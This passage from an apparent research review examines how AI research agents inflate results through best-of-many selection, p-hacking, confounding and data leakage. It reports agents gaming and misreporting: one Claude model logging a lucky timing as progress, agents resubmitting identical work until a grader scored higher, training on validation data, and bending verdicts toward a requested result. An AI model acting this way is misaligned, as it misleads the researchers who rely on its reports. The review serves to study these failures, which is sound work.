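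Luck easily accounts for that record. If 0.107 microseconds is two standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.054. If all 160 experiments timed the same program, and the times were independent and normally distributed, the fastest would be on average 2.67 standard deviations below the middle, or about 7.44 microseconds, which is faster than the "new best" of 7.473. The chance of at least one time that fast as the "new best" would be about 97%. If only 80 of the experiments were true reruns, the expected fastest time would be 7.45 microseconds and the chance 84%.

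Run times are probably not exactly normally distributed. Interference from other processes can slow a program down a lot, but nothing speeds it up much, so the fastest times tend to be closer to the median than a normal distribution predicts. For the same reason, programmers sometimes report the fastest of several timings on purpose, which is fair if the old and new code are run the same number of times.

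The model correctly distinguished noise from real improvement, but it recorded the noise as progress. Its notes include "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement", and its reasoning includes a plan to "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." Anyone who read only the record, without the notes, would have believed that the program had become faster.

Anthropic found this case by searching internal reports of problems with Claude for examples that were representative and easy to share, so one can't tell from it how often the behaviour occurs. The company says such failures recur in its models, and doubts that more persistent feedback from users would generally fix them.

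### Agents that farm a noisy score

Other teams have seen the same behaviour when agents compete for a high score. Arcadia Impact's alignment team calls it "lottery-farming" in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The team gives four to six Claude agents a research task, scores each submission and posts the scores on a leaderboard. In one run that the researcher in charge had judged a success, an agent decided the metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row.

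In another run, the agents had to improve a blog post that a language model graded. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text until the grader happened to give it a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers tried to intervene, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximize the score. A longer rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result. The task was unusual because it asked the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion, and the team suspects that this may have encouraged them to cheat. By contrast, in the team's most successful run, the metric reached its maximum almost at once. The agents could no longer gain points by luck, and they built harder tests of their own.

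Telling an agent the true goal may not stop it from choosing the best of many runs. A reader of the post asked Claude Fable to write an image-processing algorithm, allowed it 20 submissions, and told it that the true goal was the algorithm's score on a hidden test set. The last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

Wen and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Capping submissions suppressed such tricks only when the cap was as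 low as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

The agents' best method closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with 23% for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned. Choosing the best of many results probably accounts for some of that difference. Results on new data are better evidence of how well the methods work, and they were mixed. The top method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a production model, the method produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

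Agents seem to rarely resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, in at least one well-monitored setting. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 agent trajectories and excluded 2.4% for cheating, of which this kind of resubmission was one of the three main types. Making a trivial change before each submission causes the same statistical problem and is harder to detect.

### Selection inside automated research systems

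In those cases, the agent itself searched for lucky scores. The scaffold can also select lucky scores when the agent isn't looking for them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. Both systems date from 2025 and used models from that time or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2. Current agents may behave differently.

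Luo and colleagues invented a task to make sure that the models had not seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. They used the task to look for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact.

Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty when choosing benchmarks. In 82% of the runs where it chose benchmarks, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when it could see the best existing scores, and 18% when it could not. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with made-up data, and did not always mention this in the paper. In some runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where wrong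 labels should have limited accuracy to about 80%.

Luo and colleagues found that the systems chose metrics arbitrarily, with no sign that they did so to make their results look better. When the instructions listed one of two equally valid metrics first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, regardless of which scored better. When the other metric came first, it usually reported both.

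The clearest problem was selection after the fact. In both systems, the component that picks which finished experiment to develop or report has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their training and validation scores. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A component that did not use test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions.

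| Experiment picked | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, control | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The 200 trials in each condition are ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, but at least for The AI Scientist v2, the shift is so large that this hardly matters. A more serious limitation is that the study's test scores were in exactly the opposite order to the validation scores, which is rare in real experiments. The study shows that these components select on test scores, but it does not measure how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper. The developers could prevent this selection by hiding the test scores from the component.

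A finished paper usually gives no sign of the runs that weren't selected. When an AI auditor read only the paper, it caught 32% of the projects with selection after the fact and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

### How much the search inflates the score

*FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, measures inflation in the version with the best validation score by subtracting its improvement on the test data from its improvement on the validation data. A positive gap suggests that the agent has fitted its work to the validation data. Two other studies from 2026 measured similar gaps and found very different results.

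Bertran and colleagues found almost no inflation in validation scores. They had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and census data, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw their validation scores after every submission but never saw the holdout set. Validation and holdout scores rose together on all eight tasks.

Hu and Tang had small open models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. In a preregistered experiment, the final score on a set of 16 questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points,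 while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The size of the validation set explains much of the disagreement. With 16 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 12.5 points, so the best of a few candidates can easily score ten points above its true accuracy by chance. Bertran and colleagues mostly used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. With 5,000 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.4 points, and even the best of 100 equally good models would score only about one point above its true accuracy. An agent's search is therefore much more likely to produce a large gain by chance on a small safety benchmark than on a large image dataset.

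The gap between validation and holdout scores also depends on the agents' instructions and their access to data. Bertran and colleagues had told their agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. When they instead told the agents to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation data, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

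Real gains can be so large that the bias from choosing the best run doesn't matter. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve unattended runs in which agents built software to process recordings of Quran recitation. All twelve resulting programs beat the empty starting program on held-out data, by factors of 3 to 25. Some agents memorized the visible examples, but they stopped once a paragraph in the instructions disclosed that a held-out set existed. The best program had about a tenth of the error of the hand-built program then in use, and replaced it.

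Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules inside the loop, including a significance test before each change and a requirement that the winner on half of the questions also win on the other half. None reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored higher. On a question-sorting task, the significance test lost most of the available gain because, with 16 questions, it rejected real improvements along with false ones.

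Hu and Tang measured the final gain more accurately by scoring the starting version and the current version on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and removed the average bias in the reported gain. It also cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. They estimate that measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

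## Analytic choices and pressure from the person asking

An agent that runs one experiment with plenty of seeds and doesn't search for a lucky score still has to choose how to analyze the log. *Analytic flexibility* is the range of defensible choices in an analysis that can lead to different conclusions from the same data. *P-hacking* means exploiting this flexibility by varying an analysis until it gives a wanted result and reporting only that version. An agent that carries out a single analysis can still get a biased answer if it made its choices after seeing the data or with a hoped-for result in mind. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". Different data would have led the same analyst to make different choices, and an ordinary p-value doesn't account for that.

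### Three choices in the honesty log

In the ten runs from the first section, the honesty score averaged 61 without the new loss term and 63 with it (p = 0.22). Suppose the lowest-scoring run with the term, which scored 59, stopped halfway when a machine failed and then resumed from a saved copy. An agent could reasonably drop that run, because an interrupted run may not be comparable with the others. The other four runs with the term average 64, so the gain grows from two points to three and the p-value falls to about 0.045.

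The agent has done one analysis and can defend it, but it probably looked into that run's history because the score was disappointing. It would have had less reason to look if the run had scored 66. The rule is fair if the agent adopts it without knowing the scores and applies it to all ten runs.

The agent can also choose which checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, to score. It can use the last one, the one that did best on validation data, or an average of several.

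The assistant also has to decide which prompts count. A score of 61 on 200 questions means 122 honest answers. If 12 of the other 78 replies were refusals, leaving them out raises the score to 122/188, or about 65, without any change to the model. A loss term that turned some lies into refusals would raise the score if refusals were left out, but not if they counted as failures.

Choosing among three rules for checkpoints, two for interrupted runs and three for refusals gives 18 ways to analyze the same ten runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists similar choices at every stage of an AI experiment, including the model, prompt, method of parsing replies and metric, and notes that many have no principled default. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) warn that a researcher who uses a language model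 to label data can adjust the prompt or output format until the desired result appears.

Human experts also disagree when they have this much freedom in choosing an analysis. In one study, 29 teams received the same data and tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### Agents with assigned beliefs

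Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief alone can steer an agent's analytic choices. They used four disputed questions: whether immigration affects public support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and one who wants looser ones. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither told the agent to reach a particular result.

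The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. At the end, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. With 20 agents per persona, the experiment produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results from the same data, and the differences matched their beliefs. Miao and colleagues compared the immigration results with those of 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey. Both groups estimated how much welfare support changes with each percentage-point rise in a country's immigrant share. Human teams with opposing beliefs differed by an average of 2.8 points in this estimate, and the agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The gap in statistical significance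 was much wider among the agents, at 5.7 standard errors compared with 0.6 for the humans.

Some of the gap between the agents was unrelated to immigration. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, removing any real link with welfare attitudes, the two personas still differed by 0.8 points.

In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as each agent reacted to its own earlier results, and the choice of a final model widened the gap again. In one example, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected confounding between countries and added controls. A careful analyst could defend either reaction, but an agent that questions only unwelcome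 results will end up with a biased set of models. The pro-immigration agents also relied more on yearly migration flows, which tended to give positive estimates, and less on the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones.

Miao and colleagues describe this as the effect of stating a belief, without any instruction to hack the analysis, but their prompts did somewhat more than state a belief. In the immigration personas, they told the agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible, and they began every round with "Recall your perspective on this research question." They also required each agent to fit 100 models and report one. The gap might be smaller with a plainer request and no such quota, so the 72% is best read as a result for this setup. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched to Codex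 with GPT-5.4, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%) after another AI agent had checked the final scripts and repaired faulty significance tests. Pass rates in this review did not differ detectably between opposing personas. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as in a published paper, and could not tell that the agent had picked it from 100.

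The human reviewers often disagreed, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on 28 of the 40 reports. A reviewer that passed every report would have matched the majority on 31, so this agreement is weak evidence that the AI reviewer can spot a flawed analysis.

### The m-value

Since review of a single report can't reveal this kind of selection, Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with the results of other acceptable analyses. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result this extreme. Their *m-value* holds the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would. If t is the reported result, then

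m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t).

For example, if agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the honesty log and four of them show a gain of at least three points, a reported gain of three points has an m-value of 2 × 4/200, or 0.04.

The other analyses come from a procedure called *Agentic Bootstrap*. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

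1. A language model wrote one persona on each side of the question and one neutral persona.
2. Each persona guided 20 separate agent runs, and each run fitted about 100 models over ten rounds.
3. The scaffold logged every model, including those the agent would normally have discarded.
4. AI agents checked, revised and reviewed the models, which reduced roughly 6,000 to 4,392.
5. The researchers located each human team's reported results among these 4,392 and calculated the m-values.

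The agent runs cost about $100. The middle 95% of the analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. This range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling error on this question.

The human teams reported 897 analyses, and 13.5% of these had an m-value below 0.05. The expected share would be 5% if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. Among the statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues think this suggests substantial selective reporting.

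A more innocent explanation is that people analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never used. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent models of the same immigration question on 174 decisions. None of the roughly 857,000 pairings between the groups of analysts was an exact match. An exact match is a strict standard, but the lack of one suggests that a human result could be at the edge of the agents' distribution without anyone having selected it.

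A deeper objection applies to any method that counts analyses. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, points out that alternative models are not draws from a probability distribution, so someone has to decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. The post describes asking Claude Code to rerun a published study under varied assumptions. The agent summarised the results by how often they were significant, a number that has no clear meaning.

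Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value depends on the personas, prompts and agents used to produce it. When they rebuilt the collection with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. The measure is therefore fairly stable across the two agents, but both could overlook the same things.

A small m-value also cannot distinguish a cherry-picked analysis from a better one. Suppose that, in the honesty experiment, the runs with the new term were trained for 1,200 steps instead of 1,000, and only one agent in 200 notices and corrects for it. If that agent's result is the lowest of the 200, its m-value is 0.01, although it is the only credible result. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis.

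### Instructions to find support

People who ask for an analysis sometimes go beyond stating a belief and push for a particular result. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how such pressure affects the estimates of two models, using data from four published papers and eight prompts. Each combination was run ten times, for 640 sessions in all. Miao and colleagues summarise this study together with *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). They report that estimates moved only modestly by default and under prompts that merely hinted at a direction, but that explicit prompts that got around the models' safeguards could make the models inflate their estimates as a p-hacker would.

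Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025 on three datasets. They compared five prompts, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was between 34 and 66 percentage points higher under the p-hacking prompt than under the one that called the hypothesis implausible. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected more than half of the runs under the two prompts that asked for confirmation, and about a fifth under the others. Among the runs that passed, the conclusions still depended on the prompt.

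Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish two places where bias can enter. The *design layer* covers the choice of measures, samples and models, and the *verdict layer* is the step from the estimates to a claim. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times per prompt. Each agent had to write a plan before analysing anything, then state whether the data supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

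One prompt described the agent as believing the hypothesis and favouring tougher immigration laws. Claude Code and Codex both changed some of their methods, but their average estimates hardly changed. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

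Another prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis:

| Agent | Prompt | Average share of a run's estimates that were significant and favoured the hypothesis | Runs with a supportive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
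| Codex | Select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its verdicts almost completely reversed. Someone who checked only the regression tables would have concluded that the prompt had little effect. In one run, the agent wrote that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then chose a looser rule over the test that its main analysis called for. The agent was following an instruction, though the task's general rules also included "Do not tune results". Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret the behaviour as deliberate deception.

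They attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. Of Claude Code's 20 plans under the neutral prompt, 11 stated in advance what would count as support, compared with 8 under the selective prompt. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule reached a supportive verdict, while at least 6 of the 8 selective runs with a rule did. A rule therefore offers little protection if the agent can write a lenient one or reinterpret it later. Codex wrote more rules under the selective prompt, but several of them counted a significant result on either of two immigration measures as support, which builds multiple comparisons into the plan.

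A stated belief moved the estimates in Miao and colleagues' experiment but not in Alizadeh and colleagues'. Both used the same immigration surveys, but their designs differed. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, let the agents revise their approach after each round of results, and looked at the single statistical model each agent picked. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, required a plan first, and averaged over all the statistical models in a run. In the first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment, before the agents had seen any results, opposing beliefs also made almost no difference. A belief may therefore shift estimates mainly by changing how an agent reacts to results. The language models and prompts also differed between the experiments, so this explanation needs its own test.

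*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that capable models are often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressed for a particular result. It suggests that the ability to notice alternative analyses and read contextual cues may make a model both more accurate and easier to sway.

### From survey data to training logs

These experiments used survey, health, sports and trial data, and none gave an agent a log of training runs. The drift that Miao and colleagues observed should carry over to machine learning research, because research agents also read their earlier results before deciding what to do next. An agent that expects the loss term to work could inspect every disappointing run for faults and accept the good ones without checking them. The gap between estimates and verdicts should carry over too, since the agent still has to state a conclusion from a table of scores.

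Controlled experiments can leave as much room for this as surveys do. In Bertran, Fogliato and Wu's study, the 66-point difference came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the smallest difference came from an election survey. Randomisation protects the comparison between groups, but the analyst still has to choose how to handle outliers, missing data and the outcome measure.

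Machine learning has the large advantage that an agent can produce new data, whereas nobody can rerun a 1996 survey. If the agent decides, after seeing the scores, to drop interrupted runs, it can commit to that rule, train both versions with new seeds and check whether the three-point gain returns. Writing the rules down before the first run (preregistration) prevents some of the problem and takes less compute. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu also want researchers to disclose their prompts along with their code and data, so that readers can see what the agent was asked to find.

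Miao and colleagues suggest using Agentic Bootstrap on evaluations of AI models, where conclusions can depend on the choice of benchmark or metric, but they did not try it. For choices such as which checkpoint to score or how to count refusals, it could take about as little compute as it did for the survey, provided the project saved its checkpoints and replies. It would take far more for choices that require retraining, such as the learning rate or the strength of the baseline.

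No one has measured how strongly the wishes of the person asking bias a machine learning research agent, and the available cases point in different directions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied withdrew attractive claims when their own tests failed to support them, but nobody had asked those agents for a positive result. *outrunning your headlights* complains that Claude regularly wants to write a paper about a technique that lowers training loss by 0.001. An inexpensive direct test would be to give the same honesty log to 40 agents, tell half of them that the laboratory expects the loss term to work, and compare which runs the two groups drop.

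## Confounded comparisons and data leakage

An agent can write its analysis plan in advance, run plenty of seeds, report everything it tried, and still be wrong because of confounding or *data leakage*. A comparison is confounded when the runs with the new method also differ from the baseline runs in some other way. Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches training or model selection and inflates the score.

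In a confounded comparison, the difference between two scores fails to measure the effect of the method, even though both scores can be accurate. Leakage makes a score itself unreliable, so it can affect the evaluation of a single model with no comparison involved. If the same leak inflates both scores in a comparison, the difference between them may stay roughly the same, but a leak that inflates only one is also a confounder.

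Whether information counts as a leak depends on what the model is for. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, defines leakage as information that reaches model development but would not be available for the real prediction. A patient's length of stay is a fair input for predicting readmission after discharge, but it is a leak in a model used at admission to predict whether the patient will die, because the length of stay is not yet known.

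Removing a confounder doesn't remove a leak. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) trained classifiers on many collections of text, including one of homepages. Balancing topics across the two classes dealt with the topic confounder, but information shared within a snapshot still leaked through a context field. The clue was an *AUC* of 0.86, compared with 0.75 in an earlier, cleaner estimate. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The project now runs the two kinds of cleaning as separate passes.

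### What usually differs

Most confounders in machine learning comparisons are mundane:

| What differs | How it can happen in an agent's project |
|---|---|
| Tuning | The agent tries thirty learning rates for the new method and leaves the baseline on its default. |
| Compute | The new method trains for more steps, or calls the model five times per question instead of once. |
| Data | A filter written for the new method also removes broken examples that the baseline had to train on. |
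| Model size | The new component adds parameters that the baseline lacks. |
| Prompt length | The new prompt contains three worked examples as well as the instruction under test. |
| Software version | The baseline score dates from last week, before a library update or a bug fix. |

An agent that changes one variable at a time, like the one in Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment, avoids several of these. The last one can still affect its results if it compares today's run with a baseline score it recorded days ago.

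### A ten-point gain that reverses

Suppose an agent has tested the honesty loss term in twenty runs, some long and some short. The scores are again invented, and for simplicity, runs of the same kind get identical scores.

| Setting | Long runs | Short runs | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the term | 80 (8 runs) | 60 (2 runs) | 76 |
| Without the term | 82 (2 runs) | 62 (8 runs) | 66 |

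Runs with the term score ten points higher on average than runs without it. But they score two points lower among both the long runs and the short runs. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

Long runs score 20 points more than short ones, with or without the term. They make up 80% of the runs with the term and 20% of the runs without it, which raises the average score with the term by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points relative to the average without it. The term itself lowers the score by 2 points, so the agent sees a net gain of 10 points.

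A significance test won't reveal the mistake. A t-test on the two sets of ten runs gives a p-value of about 0.016, which most readers would accept as significant.

The agent should compare runs of equal length and then average the two differences, which gives −2. This doesn't prove that the term does harm. If real runs scatter by about 2.4 points, as in the first honesty experiment, the estimate has a standard error of 1.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Five runs of each kind would have lowered the standard error to 1.1 without adding any runs.

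Comparing runs of the same length is only right if the term did not determine the length. Suppose the short runs ended early because training crashed, and the term prevents crashes. Longer training would then be part of the term's benefit, and comparing runs of the same length would hide that part. The agent has to know why each run ended, which a table of scores doesn't show.

### How a search produces such a log

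An agent can produce this log without being careless at any step. It starts with eight short runs of the baseline, because it is still fixing its code and short runs give quick results. It then adds the loss term and does two more short runs. Perhaps one of them scores well by luck, or perhaps the idea just seems promising, so the agent does eight full-length runs with the term. Near the end, it does two full-length baseline runs because it has none. A script then averages the scores for each setting without accounting for run length.

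Giving promising ideas more compute is the right policy for finding the best model in limited time. It is a bad way to collect data for a comparison, because how much training a method gets depends on how good the agent judges it to be. Data quality and code version are also confounded with the method, because later runs tend to use better data and newer code, and most of them test methods the agent has come to favour.

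The blog post *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* describes a real case, in a log of graded work sessions by coding agents. Two scaffolds, Claude Code and gptme, shared the work, and Claude Code appeared to be better:

| Model used | Average grade in Claude Code | Average grade in gptme |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.650 (1,249 sessions) | – |
| Sonnet | 0.555 (738 sessions) | 0.588 (241 sessions) |
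| Cheaper models | – | 0.543 (786 sessions) |

Pooling these sessions gives Claude Code 0.61 and gptme 0.55. But many of the Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, a stronger and more expensive model, while most gptme sessions ran on cheap models. When both scaffolds used Sonnet, gptme scored 3.3 points higher. Before anyone noticed the problem, a *bandit*, an algorithm that sends more work to whichever option has scored better, had been penalising gptme because of the pooled gap. Even the Sonnet comparison could be confounded if the two scaffolds received different kinds of tasks.

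The easiest protection is to launch runs in matched pairs. Whenever the agent starts a run with the term being tested, it also starts one without it, at the same length and on the same version of the code. This at most doubles the compute. Adjusting afterwards works only for factors the agent logged. If it never recorded its library versions, for example, it can't later compare runs that used the same version.

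### How test data leaks into training

Leakage was common long before agents. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recounts that Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in computer security. It also measured the effect of leakage by adding parts of the test set to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11.

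Test data leaks into training more often because researchers process the data before splitting it than because they train on the test set on purpose. Oversampling is a typical example. When one class is rare, a common method is to create extra examples of it by blending similar real ones. If a researcher does this before the split, some of the new training examples are blends of test examples, which makes the test easier. Splitting first prevents this. Leakage also occurs when duplicates, or several records from one patient, end up on both sides of the split. For these cases, *Model validation in machine learning* recommends keeping all data from one source on the same side.

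In a language model, the leak can be in the network itself. The model should predict each word from earlier words only. If a bug lets later words influence earlier positions, prediction gets easier and the loss falls. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) points out that such a leak improves the metrics people use to select models, and may become apparent only when the model generates text. An agent that keeps changes that lower the validation loss and reverts the rest would discard most bugs, because they raise the loss, but it would keep a leak like this and build on it.

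A data leak does not always raise the score noticeably. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measures how much a leak inflates scores by running the same pipeline with and without the leak and subtracting the results. On its wine dataset, one of seven, the AUC without a leak is already 0.997, so no leak could add more than 0.003. An agent might see nothing odd there and then reuse the same faulty code on a harder problem.

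### Agents that pick leaking features

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang et al., 2026) tested whether agents pick leaking features when those raise the score. The agents had to predict from synthetic records which hospital patients would die. The available features included length of stay, procedures and complications that arose after admission. Each agent explored the data with code, then committed to a set of features and a model. In the simplest version, it had to maximize the AUC without being told when the prediction would be made. Later versions added one thing at a time. The table shows in how many of ten runs the agent used a leaking feature.

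| Instruction | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also: predict at admission, use no later information | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also: a program will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Also: feedback from that program, with a chance to repair | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

The two newer models (on the right) leaked in every run without the rule and in none with it. Zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, but the difference between the two conditions is too large to be chance. The raw records for the two older models are missing. A Claude Fable 5.1 chat run avoided the leaking features under both instructions, so the failure isn't universal.

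When an agent uses length of stay and nobody has mentioned a prediction time, Bao and colleagues blame a badly specified objective, since the agent has broken no rule. That is fair but only partly reassuring, because a competent statistician would ask when the model will be used. If an agent has to be told the rule, whoever writes its instructions has to foresee the leak, and researchers usually fall for leaks they didn't foresee.

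Optimizing for the validation score is enough to produce this behaviour, even without a language model. A simple program that repeatedly adds whichever feature most raises that score selected every leaking feature in all ten of its runs.

The leaks made bad models look like the best ones. Bao and colleagues also scored several fixed pipelines by *AUPRC*, a measure that puts more weight on finding the rare positive cases. A naive pipeline that used the leaking features scored 0.45, ahead of a clean logistic regression at 0.33. Without those features it scored 0.27, so anyone choosing by reported score would have picked the worse model. Leakage affects the AUC much less. On about 430,000 real hospital admissions, it raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUC by only 0.07, a gain that could be mistaken for ordinary progress.

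Looking for suspicious feature names is a weak defence against data leakage. A filter that blocked known names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after the researchers renamed the columns. A check that traced each feature to its source columns, and to the time when those became available, caught it every time. That check relies on the agent's declaration of where each feature came from, so it would miss a leak if the declaration were false.

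In *Automating ML for Science*, auditing models from three companies examined 40 research trajectories by frontier agents for signs that the agent had gamed the evaluation, and flagged none. By the formula used earlier for zero successes, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. The same auditors caught all five known cases from a pilot study, but those were easy to catch because the researchers had based the auditors' list of cheating patterns on them. An audit for misconduct may well also miss honest mistakes, such as oversampling before the split.

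### Choosing between a sound design and a tampered one

Confounders and data leaks are often visible in an experiment's plan, before anything runs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot them at that stage. They reconstructed experiment proposals from papers that major machine learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention, then had a model make a copy of each with a single methodological flaw. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the edit changes about 2% of it. The model being tested reads the research question and both designs, then picks the sounder one.

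In one such pair, the question was whether a classifier that first identifies human-readable concepts does better than an ordinary neural network. The tampered version limits the ordinary network to as many parameters as the last, tiny stage of the concept-based system, "to ensure fair comparison". The concept detectors have parameters of their own, so this limit severely weakens the baseline and makes model size a confounder while appearing to control for it.

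Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the planted flaws. Separate categories cover unfair comparisons (one method gets more tuning, more information or a stronger prompt), metrics that don't match the claim, setups in which the mechanism under test could never matter, theorems whose assumptions no longer hold, degenerate comparisons, and circular evaluations. Data leakage accounts for 2.8%, or about 52 pairs, which is too few to say much about leakage.

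Each model saw each of the 1,858 pairs of designs twice, once in each order, and got full credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, and on 871 pairs it chose the original in one order and the flawed design in the other. In 92% of those cases, its reasoning correctly explained the planted flaw when it chose the original.

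Models that wrongly chose the tampered design tended to excuse a flaw because it was standard practice in the field, repeat the design's justification, or mistake extra detail for rigour. One model noticed that the tampered design leaked label information through its captions, but preferred it anyway because the design disclosed the leak.

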